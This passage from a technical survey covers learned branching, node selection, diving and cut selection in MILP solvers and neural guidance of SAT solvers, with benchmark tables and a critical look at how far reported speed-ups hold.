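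### Learning both tree decisions together

Liu and colleagues' Seq-BnB makes both decisions from a shared record of the search. The record is a sequence with an entry for each node created or updated, each node selected and each split. An attention network, the core component of a transformer, processes up to 500 recent entries and always keeps those for the open nodes.

Seq-BnB chooses a node by scoring each open node using its entry in this sequence, without first solving the node's relaxation. It chooses a branching variable by combining the sequence with a graph of the current relaxation and scoring each candidate. The branching labels come from strong branching. The node labels favour the deepest open node that still contains a known optimum. If no such node remains, they favour the open node with the best bound, so the training target changes from finding an optimal solution to proving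 optimality.

The table gives average seconds, then average nodes, for 100 problems of each kind.

| Problems | Pseudocosts + estimate | Pseudocosts + learned node comparison | 2019 graph network + estimate | Seq-BnB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 3.7 / 37 | 3.6 / 39 | 3.0 / 32 | 2.8 / 29 |
| Auctions | 11.0 / 887 | 29.8 / 1,807 | 10.1 / 292 | 10.6 / 252 |
| Facility location | 41 / 227 | 31 / 265 | 29 / 180 | 30 / 164 |
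| Independent set | 9.9 / 102 | 7.8 / 157 | 6.5 / 38 | 6.4 / 37 |
| Set covering, larger | 26 / 667 | 46 / 697 | 29 / 463 | 37 / 403 |
| Auctions, larger | 2,174 / 21,106 | 1,527 / 66,897 | 619 / 11,772 | 791 / 5,134 |
| Facility location, larger | 748 / 1,390 | 1,407 / 3,612 | 747 / 1,476 | 622 / 1,249 |
| Independent set, larger | 1,218 / 13,517 | 601 / 16,559 | 460 / 6,086 | 412 / 1,180 |

Seq-BnB processed the fewest nodes in all eight rows but was the fastest in only four. On larger set covering problems, it processed 40% fewer nodes than pseudocosts but took 45% longer, because it has to maintain the sequence and run the network at every decision. The comparison leaves out reliability pseudocost branching, which is SCIP's default and a stronger rule than pseudocosts alone.

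Liu and colleagues also trained versions that learned only one of the two decisions and left the other to a standard rule. Adding learned node selection to learned branching reduced the node count by 8% to 27% and the time by 8% to 24%, depending on the problem family. Adding learned branching to learned node selection saved more time, between 20% and 61%. Both decisions contribute, but branching seems to matter more on these problems.

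The version that learned only branching needed more nodes than the 2019 graph network on all four families, even though it had the search history. Seq-BnB's advantage over the older network therefore appeared only when it learned both decisions. Shortening the history from 500 entries to 100 made the trees between 22% and 42% larger.

### Guessing part of a solution

Node selection reaches good solutions by moving through the tree. A network can also predict variable values directly, as in Neural Diving, which Nair and colleagues developed at DeepMind and Google. A graph network takes the whole problem as input and predicts the probability that each 0-1 variable is 1. A second output determines which variables to fix at their predicted values. SCIP then solves the smaller problem that remains.

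The training data are feasible solutions that SCIP found on earlier problems, which need not be optimal. For a minimisation problem, a solution with cost c gets the weight

w = exp(−c) / Σ exp(−c′),

where the sum covers all the solutions collected for that problem. Two solutions with costs of 10 and 11 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If someone expresses the same costs in units ten times smaller, as 100 and 110, the better solution gets almost all the weight, even though the problem hasn't changed. Nair and colleagues note this dependence on scale but did not correct for it.

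The network predicts each variable separately, so it can't represent alternative combinations of values. If one good solution sets x to 1 and y to 0 and an equally good one does the reverse, the network can at best give each variable a probability of one half. Leaving such variables unfixed lets SCIP choose a consistent combination. Nair and colleagues trained several networks that fix different shares of the variables, usually between 10% and 95%, to produce smaller problems of various sizes.

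Fixing variables can remove the optimum. In the budget problem, the relaxation funds all of B, so a network might fix B at 1. That leaves a budget of 5, which is too little for A, so the best remaining solution is B and C, worth 17. SCIP can prove that 17 is optimal for the smaller problem, but the original problem has a solution worth 19.

The solver is again guaranteed to find the optimum if it treats 17 only as an incumbent and keeps the original tree. The root's bound of 21.8 is higher than 17, so the search continues. The solver splits on A, prunes the child without A because its bound is also 17, and finds a solution with value 19 below the other child. The wrong guess adds only the time spent on the smaller problem.

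### What the 2020 system gained

On collections of similar problems, Neural Diving came within 1% of the best known value 3 to 10 times as fast as SCIP with settings tuned for each collection. It was better at finding good solutions quickly than at finding the very best. On electricity grid problems and MIPLIB, SCIP eventually brought more problems within the target gap than Neural Diving did.

Nair and colleagues also applied a modified version to unsolved MIPLIB problems and found new best solutions to three. They trained a separate network for each problem on variants of that problem, some with variables fixed at their values in the previous best solution. They then used the commercial solver Gurobi to complete the network's predictions. The improvements were small, such as lowering the objective value from 3,121.42 to 3,121.29, and they did not prove that the new solutions were optimal.

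For the proof, the team trained a second network, Neural Branching, to imitate strong branching. Solving the trial linear programs on large problems was too slow even for collecting training data, so they wrote a program that approximately solves many of them at once on a graphics processor. On Google's packing problems, the program produced 12 times as much training data in the same time.

The table compares both systems with tuned SCIP on the five collections with the largest problems. A factor of 2 means the average gap was half as large.

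| Problems | Neural Branching alone: dual gap | Best learned combination: primal-dual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying neural networks | 20× better | At least 10,000× better |
| Electricity grid | 2× better | 2× better |
| Google packing | 1.5× better midway, then level | 10% gap reached 5× as fast, then level |
| Google planning | Similar | Similar |
| MIPLIB | Similar | 1.5× better |

The MIPLIB improvement came from Neural Diving with SCIP's own branching rule, so it is evidence about finding good solutions and provides little evidence about learned branching. The factor of 10,000 is a ratio of gaps, not a speedup, and it can become arbitrarily large as the smaller gap approaches zero. Both systems had two CPU cores, but the learned system also used two GPUs.

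In 2020, these were unusually large gains for learned guidance on real problems, many with thousands to a million variables and constraints. However, the team measured these gains against SCIP and tested only Neural Diving against Gurobi, on two collections of problems. There, Neural Diving reached a 1% primal gap 3 to 3.6 times as fast as Gurobi by solving many smaller problems in parallel.

### Diving inside the full search

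*Learning to Dive in Branch and Bound* (Paulus and Krause, 2023) uses predicted solutions in SCIP's ordinary search. Its method, L2Dive, also trains a graph network on good solutions, but tightens the bounds of one variable at a time and re-solves the relaxation after each step. It starts with the variables whose predicted values conflict with the relaxation's dual values. If the prediction is feasible, tightening the bounds of all these variables makes the prediction an optimal solution of the tightened relaxation. A failed dive wastes time and removes nothing from the main tree.

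On the four standard families, L2Dive's solutions were closer to the optimum than those of any standard diving rule in SCIP. Its average distance from the optimum was 13% smaller than the best rule's on auctions and 72% smaller on independent set. The network's raw predictions were often infeasible or poor, so L2Dive needed the repeated relaxations to reach good solutions.

Paulus and Krause then measured total solving time on neural network verification problems. SCIP took 56 seconds on average with its default settings, 50 with diving rules tuned for these problems and 40 with L2Dive. Here, better early solutions shortened the whole run, including the proof. SCIP took 54 seconds with diving switched off, so its default diving rules gave no benefit on these problems. It is therefore fairer to compare L2Dive with the tuned rules, against which it reduced solving time by 20%.

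A solver's default settings are a weak baseline when only solution quality matters. In some methods, a trained model repeatedly chooses a subset of the variables in the best solution found so far, and a solver re-optimises them while the others stay fixed. Scavuzzo and colleagues point out that choosing the subset at random also often beats running the solver continuously, because the solver spends much of its effort proving bounds. A study therefore has to beat random selection to show that learning helps.

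### Selecting cuts

A cut changes the relaxation. In the budget problem, the valid cut A + B ≤ 1 removes the relaxation's fractional solution. The relaxation's best value then falls from 21.8 to 19, and its solution becomes the whole-number choice of A and C. The tree shrinks from five nodes to one, whereas giving the solver the optimal solution in advance saved no nodes.

The constraint A + B + C ≤ 2 is also valid, because all three projects together cost 15. But the relaxation's solution already satisfies it, so adding it doesn't change that solution. A model that selects cuts has to tell useful cuts from useless ones. All the cuts it chooses from are valid, so a bad choice can waste time but can't produce a wrong answer, whereas an invalid cut written by a language model can.

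Tang, Agrawal and Faenza (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Integer Programming*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to choose which cutting plane to add next. The network takes as input the current relaxation and candidate cuts that the solver derives from the relaxation's fractional solution. The solver adds the chosen cut and solves the relaxation again, and the reward is the improvement in the bound. Because the network learns from the total reward over many rounds, it can favour a cut that improves the bound little at first but makes later cuts more effective. It outperformed hand-designed selection rules, including on problems larger than those it had trained on.

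Paulus, Zarpellon and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Cut by Looking Ahead*, instead used an expert that solves the relaxation with each candidate cut added separately and measures how far the bound moves. In the budget problem, it would score A + B ≤ 1 at about 2.8 and A + B + C ≤ 2 at 0. This is the equivalent of strong branching for cuts and is also too slow for regular use, so the team trained a graph network to imitate the expert's choices. The network selected better cuts than the standard rules on several families of generated problems.

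Both methods train on improvement in the bound, so they directly help prove optimality. But a better bound after a fixed number of cuts doesn't guarantee a shorter run, because the added constraints slow down every later node. There are also proofs that scores based on bound improvement can be misleading.

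## Guiding SAT solvers

SAT solvers determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Like MILP solvers, they search a tree of decisions and add constraints along the way. But they don't solve linear programs, and most of them choose variables by a rule that takes almost no time. To speed up a SAT solver, a network therefore has to make better choices than this rule, and those choices have to save more time than the network takes to run. In a MILP solver, a network can save time by imitating strong branching with less computation.

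### Clauses, propagation and conflicts

A formula consists of clauses. Each clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. For example, the clause ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c means "not a, or not b, or c". It rules out only the case where a and b are true and c is false.

Once all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true, so the solver sets it immediately. This step, called unit propagation, can leave another clause with only one unassigned literal, so a single assignment may set off a long chain of others.

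The DPLL method propagates after every decision. If every literal in some clause becomes false, the solver has reached a conflict and backtracks to try the other value of its latest decision. If both values of the first variable lead only to conflicts, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which also works out what caused each conflict. Suppose a formula contains the clauses ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c and ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c. The solver sets a to true, then twenty unrelated variables, then b to true. The first clause now forces c to be true, which makes every literal in the second clause false. Setting a and b to true is enough to cause this conflict, so the solver records a new clause, ¬a ∨ ¬b, and undoes every decision made after a. The new clause then forces b to be false. Without it, the solver could run into the same conflict for each of the roughly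 one million combinations of the twenty variables' values.

A learned clause follows logically from the existing clauses, whichever decisions led the solver to it. As in branch-and-bound, the choice of variable therefore can't change the answer. Solvers also restart from time to time, undoing all their decisions but keeping the learned clauses. If a solver derives a clause with no literals, the formula is unsatisfiable and the derivation is a proof of this. The length of the proof depends on the solver's inference steps as well as its decisions.

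At each decision, a SAT solver chooses a variable and the value to try first. Solvers usually choose the variable using an activity score. They usually set it to the value it last had, a rule known as phase saving.

### Why the activity score is hard to beat

The activity score ranks variables by how often they have recently taken part in conflicts. After conflict number t, the score of a variable x is

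activity(x) = Σᵢ ρ^(t − i),

where the sum runs over the conflicts i in which x took part, and ρ is a number below 1. MiniSat, a small open-source solver common in research, uses ρ = 0.95. A variable that took part in the latest conflict and in one ten conflicts earlier scores 1 + 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1.60. A variable that took part in five conflicts in a row, the last of them fifty conflicts ago, scores only about 0.35. The solver branches on the unassigned variable with the highest score.

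Like a pseudocost, the score is a small model that the solver fits during the run, but it changes much faster. *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (Selsam and Bjørner, 2019) reports that solvers average about 10,000 conflicts a second. At that rate, a conflict's weight in the score halves in little more than a millisecond. This fast decay keeps the search on a group of related clauses until it has dealt with them. A network may need hundreds or thousands of milliseconds to process one industrial formula, even on a graphics processor, and by then the solver is working on other clauses.

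Solvers usually set all activity scores to zero at the start, so the first decisions use no information about the formula. In *Can Q-Learning with Graph Networks Learn a Generalizable Branching Heuristic*, Kurin, Whiteson and colleagues (2019) identify this warm-up period as the time when a network can help most.

### Calling a network during the search

The networks in this area descend from NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained to solve formulas without the help of an existing solver in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with a vertex for every literal and every clause. Edges join each literal to its negation and to the clauses that contain it. The training formulas came in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed in a single literal. The network learned only from whether each formula was satisfiable.

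On formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT gave the right label 85% of the time, and its internal state yielded a valid solution for 70% of the satisfiable ones. But it performed much worse than ordinary solvers, and it provides no proof when it labels a formula unsatisfiable. Later researchers therefore kept the graph representation of formulas and put the network inside a solver.

Selsam and Bjørner did this with NeuroCore, which predicts which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that is contradictory by itself. In the triangle problem from the first section, the constraint 2a = 1 corresponds to such a core, and splitting on any variable outside it only made the tree larger. To get more than 150,000 training examples, Selsam and Bjørner split hard formulas into easier ones until a solver could refute them within a minute, then extracted the core variables from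 the proofs.

NeuroCore takes the original clauses as input, together with the shortest learned clauses, and gives each variable i a number vᵢ. The solver then overwrites all its activity scores at once:

activity(xᵢ) ← 10,000 × n × softmax(v/τ)ᵢ,

where n is the number of variables and τ = 0.25 controls how far the scores spread. The average new score is 10,000, whereas a variable in MiniSat can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 from conflicts alone. But a score of 10,000 decays to 20 after about 120 conflicts, or roughly a hundredth of a second. MiniSat calls the network only once every 100 seconds, so the activity score still makes nearly all the decisions. The intended benefit is that the reset moves the search to a more important part of the formula.

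With NeuroCore, MiniSat solved 205 of the 400 formulas from the 2018 SAT Competition within 5,000 seconds each, up from 187 without it. Glucose, a solver derived from MiniSat, improved from 186 to 206, and Z3 from 161 to 170. The running times include the network's computation, which ran on 20 graphics processors shared by the 400 parallel runs.

Two results cast doubt on this explanation. Of MiniSat's 18 extra formulas, 16 were satisfiable, and a satisfiable formula has no unsatisfiable core. When Selsam and Bjørner replaced the network's output with random numbers, Glucose solved just as many competition formulas as it had with NeuroCore. (An earlier version of their study reported that random scores greatly hurt performance, but a bug had applied them at every decision.) On these formulas, most or all of the gain therefore came from occasionally disturbing the activity scores.

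NeuroCore's predictions did matter on a private collection of 303 hard scheduling problems, where they helped Glucose solve 20% more problems within an hour, while random scores made it solve 2.5% fewer. The training data included easier subproblems of these problems, so the result applies to a user who solves many problems from one source.

Kurin and colleagues' Graph-Q-SAT makes decisions directly. Its network takes the unassigned variables and unsatisfied clauses as input and estimates the total future reward for setting each variable to true or false. The reward is −0.1 for every decision until the search ends. Kurin and colleagues trained the network on 800 satisfiable random formulas with 50 variables and three literals per clause.

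On new formulas of this kind, MiniSat needed more than twice as many decisions as Graph-Q-SAT. With 250 variables, the ratio was almost four on satisfiable formulas and between 1.3 and 1.6 on unsatisfiable ones. The network helped even when it made only the first ten decisions and the activity score made the rest, which supports the warm-up explanation. Graph-Q-SAT was less reliable on formulas that encoded graph colouring, where it needed fewer decisions than MiniSat at the five smaller sizes but about one and a half times as many at the largest.

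A simple calculation shows when fewer decisions also mean less time. Suppose MiniSat alone makes T decisions, each followed by propagation that takes time P. If the network reduces the number of decisions by a factor S and needs K calls of length I, it saves time when

K × I < (1 − 1/S) × T × P.

MiniSat needs a median of 38 decisions on satisfiable formulas with 50 variables, so Graph-Q-SAT can save very little there. With 250 variables, MiniSat needs about 62,000 decisions, and calling Graph-Q-SAT's network ten times shortened the running time for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Kurin and colleagues nevertheless say that Graph-Q-SAT isn't ready to compete on industrial problems.

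### One prediction before the search

Calling the network only once, before the search begins, adds little to the runtime of long runs. *NeuroBack* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) adds such a call to the solver Kissat to predict variables' values. Its network is trained to predict the backbone, the set of variables that take the same value in every solution. In a formula with the clauses a, ¬a ∨ b and b ∨ c, both a and b must be true and c may be either, so a and b form the backbone. Giving a backbone variable the wrong value always leads to a conflict eventually.

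Wang and colleagues trained the network on about 120,000 satisfiable formulas. Half of them were copies of the others with the backbone variables negated, so that true and false were equally common answers. On competition formulas held out from training, the network predicted 89% of backbone values correctly. NeuroBack then applies it to all variables, assuming that a network that predicts backbone values can also predict the values that most solutions share.

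Kissat solved 203 formulas from the 2022 SAT Competition with these starting values and 193 without them, counting only the 308 of 400 formulas that the network could process within its memory limit. A prediction took 1.8 seconds on average on an ordinary processor, which is negligible when a run may last 5,000 seconds. The gain is modest, but Kissat is a much stronger baseline than MiniSat. Phase saving also limits how long the prediction can directly affect the search, because it replaces the predicted value once the solver has assigned the variable.

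Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, tried the same approach with the order of the variables. They first measured how much the choice of first variable matters. For each of several formulas, they put each of 50 variables first 1,000 times, with the others in random order. On a random formula with 250 variables, solving was 5.6% faster with the best first variable than with the median one. On four industrial formulas, the advantage ranged from 0.8% to 22.5%.

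They then compared three ways of finding a good order for a network to learn:

- Conflict labelling solves the formula once and ranks variables by the number of conflicts they took part in.
- First-variable labelling ranks each variable by the average amount of propagation in runs where it comes first.
- Genetic labelling starts from random orders, keeps the one that needs the least propagation and repeatedly tries random swaps in it.

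The network's predicted order sets the initial activity scores. After training on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables, the network reduced propagation on formulas with up to 200 variables, in some cases by more than half. On a collection of random, combinatorial and pseudo-industrial formulas (generated by programs to resemble industrial ones), the first-variable and genetic methods reduced propagation in CaDiCaL by 10% to 20%, but the benefit disappeared for formulas that needed more than about 100,000 propagations. The methods had no clear benefit in MiniSat on this collection.

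These figures exclude the time the network takes to run. On an ordinary processor, Eriksson and colleagues found that, for random formulas, the prediction saved more time than it took only from about 150 variables upwards. The gains shrink quickly beyond 200 variables, so the method clearly saves time only in a narrow range of sizes.

On the main track of the 2024 SAT Competition, the predicted order made no significant difference to either solver. Only conflict labelling was practical for training on such large formulas, because the other two methods require solving each formula many times. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that good orders may be harder to predict for complicated formulas, and that the solver's own scores soon overwrite the initial order. The second explanation fits the speed at which activity decays, but the study did not measure the overwriting. When the researchers added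 the order back at every restart, using actual conflict labels instead of predictions, MiniSat did worse on the larger formulas than when it received the order only once. Adding the order repeatedly probably interfered with the adaptation that makes the activity score effective.

### Weights that last for the whole search

Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, found a way to make a single prediction last without replacing the solver's score. Their method, RLAF, gives each variable a fixed positive weight w(x). At every decision, the solver picks

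x̂ = argmax w(x) × Score(x),

the variable for which the product is largest. Suppose two variables have activities of 1.6 and 1.2. The solver would normally pick the first, but if their weights are 1 and 1.5, the products are 1.6 and 1.8 and it picks the second. If the first variable's activity later rises to 2, the solver picks that one again. The weights shift every decision, while the score continues to adapt.

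Glucose applies the weight by adding w(x) × Δ instead of Δ to a variable's activity after a conflict, which takes one extra multiplication. The network also gives each variable a polarity, the value to try first, although phase saving can override it later.

The network processes the formula once and produces two numbers per variable, μ(x) and ρ(x). During training, RLAF uses them to draw random weights and polarities:

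w(x) = exp(μ(x) + 0.1 × ε), where ε comes from a standard normal distribution, and

p(x) = true with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−ρ(x))).

At the start of training, both outputs are zero for every variable, so all the weights are close to 1 and each polarity is equally likely to be positive or negative. Training therefore begins near the solver's usual choice of variable, and the random variation lets the training procedure identify which changes help.

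The network learns from a reward, without expert labels. The solver runs with each sampled set of weights, and the reward is minus the number of decisions it needs. Each run counts as the result of a single action, which avoids credit assignment within the run. Tönshoff and Grohe also tried processor time as the reward, but the measurements were noisy and made training less stable.

Rewards from different formulas aren't comparable, because one formula may need a thousand times as many decisions as another. RLAF therefore draws 40 samples for each formula and compares them only with one another. If Rⱼ is the reward for sample j, its group-relative advantage is

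Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Suppose four samples lead to 100, 200, 300 and 400 decisions. Their mean reward is −250 and the standard deviation is about 112, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If every run had taken a hundred times as many decisions, the advantages would be the same.

Training then makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Let rⱼ be the probability of sample j under the updated network divided by its probability under the previous one. The objective is the average of

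min(rⱼAⱼ, clip(rⱼ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) × Aⱼ),

where "clip" limits rⱼ to the given range and δ is 0.1 or 0.2. With δ = 0.2, making a good sample more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain. A further term penalises large changes in the network's predictions. This procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a simpler form of the proximal policy optimisation mentioned earlier, and researchers also use it to train language models on problems with checkable answers.

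Training ran for 2,000 rounds, each with 100 formulas and 4,000 solver runs. To make these eight million runs feasible, Tönshoff and Grohe trained on formulas that the solver could finish in a fraction of a second. Training still took one to two days for each combination of solver and problem family. After training, RLAF uses the most probable weight and polarity for each variable instead of drawing them at random.

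They tested it on Glucose, which uses activity scores, and March, which uses look-ahead. Look-ahead tries out candidate variables and measures how much each would simplify the formula, so it resembles strong branching. The table gives average times in seconds for the hardest test problems in each family. These times include the network's time, which was about a tenth of a second or less.

| Problems | Glucose | Glucose with RLAF | March | March with RLAF |
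|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 400 variables, satisfiable | 598 | 187 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Random, 400 variables, unsatisfiable | 1,896 | 1,113 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Colouring, 600 vertices, satisfiable | 25 | 12 | 27 | 19 |
| Colouring, 600 vertices, unsatisfiable | 194 | 155 | 314 | 197 |
| Breaking a cipher, unsatisfiable | 162 | 65 | 467 | 169 |

RLAF made Glucose more than twice as fast in three of the five rows and March almost three times as fast on the cipher problems. It did not speed up March on unsatisfiable random formulas. The test problems are much harder than the training examples, so the weights carry over to longer searches, at least within a problem family.

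The choice of solver can matter far more than the guidance. On unsatisfiable random formulas, March without a network was 40 times as fast as Glucose with RLAF. RLAF cut Glucose's decisions on these formulas by 6% and its running time by 41%, so most of the gain came from spending less time on each decision, which the reward didn't measure.

Tönshoff and Grohe also trained the same network to predict cores or backbones and turned those predictions into weights. With Glucose as the solver, RLAF was faster than these alternatives in every comparison except on the smallest satisfiable random formulas, where backbone predictions did slightly better. On colouring and cipher problems, the variables with high RLAF weights mostly belonged to an unsatisfiable core, although RLAF was not trained to predict cores. The weights learned with Glucose and with March were also correlated, at between 0.73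 and 0.85. The network therefore seems to have learned properties of the formulas rather than quirks of one solver, within the limits of what such graph networks can distinguish.

The tests did not include large industrial formulas, so they don't show whether lasting weights would succeed where Eriksson and colleagues' initial order failed.

### Learning from rival decisions

RLAF compares complete runs, so it doesn't measure whether a particular decision was good when the solver made it. *SAT-ACT* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares individual decisions by trying several from the same point in a search. Strong branching is similar, but it solves only the two child relaxations. SAT-ACT lets the solver continue after each trial decision, often until it has solved the formula. It runs these trials only to collect training data.

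For each training formula, SAT-ACT selects up to six points in the search and up to eight variables at each. The candidates include the solver's own choice, variables with high activity, variables that appear in many short clauses and some random ones. SAT-ACT tests both values of each variable in separate runs, up to 16 per point. Each run repeats the original search up to the chosen point, forces one decision and then lets the solver continue as usual. SAT-ACT records whether the run finished within its limit and how many conflicts, propagations, decisions and restarts it took.

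Three criteria determine whether decision A was better than decision B:

1. Completion: A's run finished within the limit and B's did not.
2. Trajectory Pareto: both runs finished, A's was no worse on any of the four counts, and it was better on at least one.
3. Terminal closure: both runs finished, but A's reached the answer more directly. For a satisfiable formula, the best result is a solution with no further decisions, conflicts or restarts, and the next best is one with further decisions only. For an unsatisfiable formula, the better result is a proof without another decision.

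SAT-ACT records a preference for A over B only if at least one of its three criteria favours A and none favours B. Under the second criterion, A is better if its run took 100 conflicts and 5,000 propagations, B's took 120 and 6,000, and the other counts were equal. If B's run had taken only 4,000 propagations, the second criterion would favour neither, because it doesn't weigh conflicts against propagations. Together, the three criteria ordered between 71% and 79% of the pairs, most of them through the second criterion.

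The network learns to give the better decision of each pair a higher score. The loss for a pair is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the better decision's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when d is 2. The network also learns to copy the solver's choice, but only where no tested alternative proved better. Copying it everywhere made the results worse than learning from the preferences alone.

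Sun and colleagues first tested SAT-ACT on three families of generated formulas with 40 to 200 variables. One comes from NeuroSAT's random generator, and the other two, Community Attachment and Popularity-Similarity, are pseudo-industrial. They rebuilt the earlier methods on the same solver, CaDiCaL 3.0.0. The table shows the change in conflicts relative to CaDiCaL alone and the range, across the families, of the network's average time per formula. RLAF calls its network once, and the others call theirs up to five times.

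| Method | NeuroSAT generator | Community Attachment | Popularity-Similarity | Network time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCore | −38% | −6% | −22% | 48–109 |
| Graph-Q-SAT | −24% | −7% | −4% | 103–251 |
| RLAF | −27% | −23% | −20% | 15–24 |
| SAT-ACT | −42% | −21% | −44% | 69–101 |

SAT-ACT had the largest reduction on two families and came just behind RLAF on the third. But these counts exclude the time spent running the network, and CaDiCaL often solves such formulas within milliseconds. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that running the network takes longer than the time it saves here, so these percentage reductions don't make solving faster overall.

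The advantage also shrank on larger formulas from the same families. With up to three calls and no retraining, SAT-ACT reduced conflicts by 28% on the NeuroSAT generator's formulas, but by only about 4% on the other two families. On the median Popularity-Similarity formula, it needed less than half as many propagations as CaDiCaL, but across all formulas in that family it needed only 4% fewer. It helped on most of them but hardly at all on the few that accounted for most of the propagations.

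The test on competition formulas does include the time spent running the network. Sun and colleagues trained a separate network on formulas from the 2017 to 2022 SAT Competitions, then ran CaDiCaL with up to three calls to the network on the 1,200 formulas from 2023 to 2025. Each call took eight to ten seconds on an ordinary processor. The last two columns show the average time, counting each unsolved formula as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit.

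| Competition | Solved by CaDiCaL | Solved with SAT-ACT | Average time, CaDiCaL | Average time, SAT-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 251 | 251 | 4,171 | 4,151 |
| 2024 | 264 | 266 | 3,989 | 3,952 |
| 2025 | 253 | 256 | 4,214 | 4,095 |

SAT-ACT solved 21 formulas that CaDiCaL alone did not but missed 16 that CaDiCaL alone solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that SAT-ACT is faster. On the 752 formulas both solved, it reduced total time by 10%, including the network's time, and was faster on 448. Both versions ran with two of CaDiCaL's default settings changed, so the gain over default CaDiCaL may be different.

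## How far the reported speed-ups hold

Most of the speed-ups in the previous sections are averages over a few dozen to a few hundred runs. The size of these speed-ups depends on how researchers compute the average, when they stop a run and which computer they use.

### What an average running time means

Running times differ enormously between problems, so an ordinary average mostly reflects the slowest few. Studies of learned branching therefore report the shifted geometric mean. For running times t₁, …, tₙ and a shift s, usually one second, it is

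[(t₁ + s) × … × (tₙ + s)]^(1/n) − s.

Doubling the time on one problem changes the shifted geometric mean by about the same proportion whether the problem takes a minute or an hour. The shift keeps a tiny difference, such as 0.01 seconds against 0.02, from counting as a doubling.

The choice of average can change which rule appears faster. Suppose rule A solves three problems in 1, 10 and 1,000 seconds, and rule B solves them in 2, 20 and 500. B has the lower ordinary average, at 174 seconds to A's 337, but A has the lower shifted geometric mean, at 27 seconds to B's 31. Someone who has to solve all three problems would still prefer B.

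A time limit hides part of the difference between rules. If one rule would need two hours and another ten, both are recorded as 3,600 seconds under a one-hour limit. Node counts from unfinished runs are also too low, because those runs processed only part of their trees. Many studies average nodes only over the problems that every rule solved, which leaves out the hardest ones. Bayramoğlu and colleagues instead drop only the problems that no rule solved, and usually give each remaining unfinished run the largest node count among the solved problems of the same family and size.

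Results also vary with the solver's random seed, which can change how it breaks ties. Researchers therefore repeat each problem with different seeds, typically using three or five seeds on each of 20 problems. This reduces the effect of luck on each problem, but the sample is still only 20 problems.

Even with these precautions, results for the same network differ between studies. In the original study, the 2019 graph network took 11% less time on a GPU than SCIP's default rule on the largest set covering problems. Gupta and colleagues measured a 19% reduction in a similar setup in 2020. In 2026, Bayramoğlu and colleagues retrained the network, ran it with a newer version of SCIP on problems of the same size, and found it 18% slower than the default. A 10% speed-up in one study is therefore weak evidence that a rule will be faster elsewhere.

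### Fewer nodes, more time

Tree size is a convenient measure because it doesn't depend on the computer's speed, but it leaves out the time spent on each decision. In another invented example, a solver with a hand-designed rule processes 10,000 nodes. At each node it spends 10 milliseconds solving the relaxation and 1 millisecond choosing a variable, so the run lasts 110 seconds. A network halves the tree to 5,000 nodes but takes 15 milliseconds to choose each variable, so its run lasts 125 seconds.

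Let t be the time for a relaxation, N₁ and d₁ the hand-designed rule's node count and decision time, and N₂ and d₂ the network's. The network saves time only when

N₂(t + d₂) < N₁(t + d₁).

In the example, it would have to choose in less than 12 milliseconds.

Bayramoğlu and colleagues found that, on medium set covering problems, a model that builds smaller search trees can still take longer. Running on a CPU, the 2019 network averaged 1,932 nodes and 125 seconds, while a much simpler learned model averaged 2,337 nodes and 40 seconds. On a GPU, the network built the same trees in 48 seconds.

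In *Rethinking Branching on Exact Combinatorial Optimization Solver* (2024), Kuang, Wang and colleagues found that the 2019 network took 10.5 milliseconds per decision on a CPU and 3.2 milliseconds on a GPU for the largest auction problems.

### Running the network without a graphics processor

MILP solvers usually run on CPUs, and many users don't have a powerful GPU. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested the 2019 network on a CPU, along with a hybrid model designed for CPUs. Times are averages in seconds, and each run was limited to 2,700 seconds.

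| Problems | SCIP's default | Network, CPU | Hybrid, CPU | Network, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location, medium | 214 | 210 | 136 | 150 |
| Facility location, large | 795 | 749 | 532 | 628 |
| Set covering, medium | 95 | 242 | 64 | 54 |
| Set covering, large | 1,888 | 2,700 | 1,843 | 1,536 |
| Auctions, medium | 26 | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| Auctions, large | 211 | 258 | 217 | 121 |
| Independent set, medium | 173 | 625 | 131 | 64 |
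| Independent set, large | 1,947 | 2,331 | 1,823 | 1,159 |

Across all twelve comparisons, including those on small problems, the network on a CPU was slower than the default in seven and faster in five. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the network isn't competitive without a GPU. That is clearly true for set covering, where it finished none of the large runs, but less clearly true for facility location.

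The hybrid runs the graph network only once, at the root. This works because the subproblems in the tree share most of their structure with the original problem. For each variable, the graph network produces two lists of numbers, β and γ. At every later node, a small layered network reads a list of easily computed features for each candidate and turns them into intermediate values h. It then replaces these with

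h ← β × h + γ

before computing the candidate's score. A variable's place in the original problem can thus change how much its current features matter, without the solver having to process the graph again.

The hybrid agreed with strong branching slightly less often than the full network did, but it took 24% to 40% less time than SCIP's default on medium problems. On large problems, it took 33% less time on facility location and at most 6% less on set covering and independent set, but 3% more on auctions. The average for large independent set problems overstates the hybrid's reliability, since it solved 15 of 60 runs and the default solved 21.

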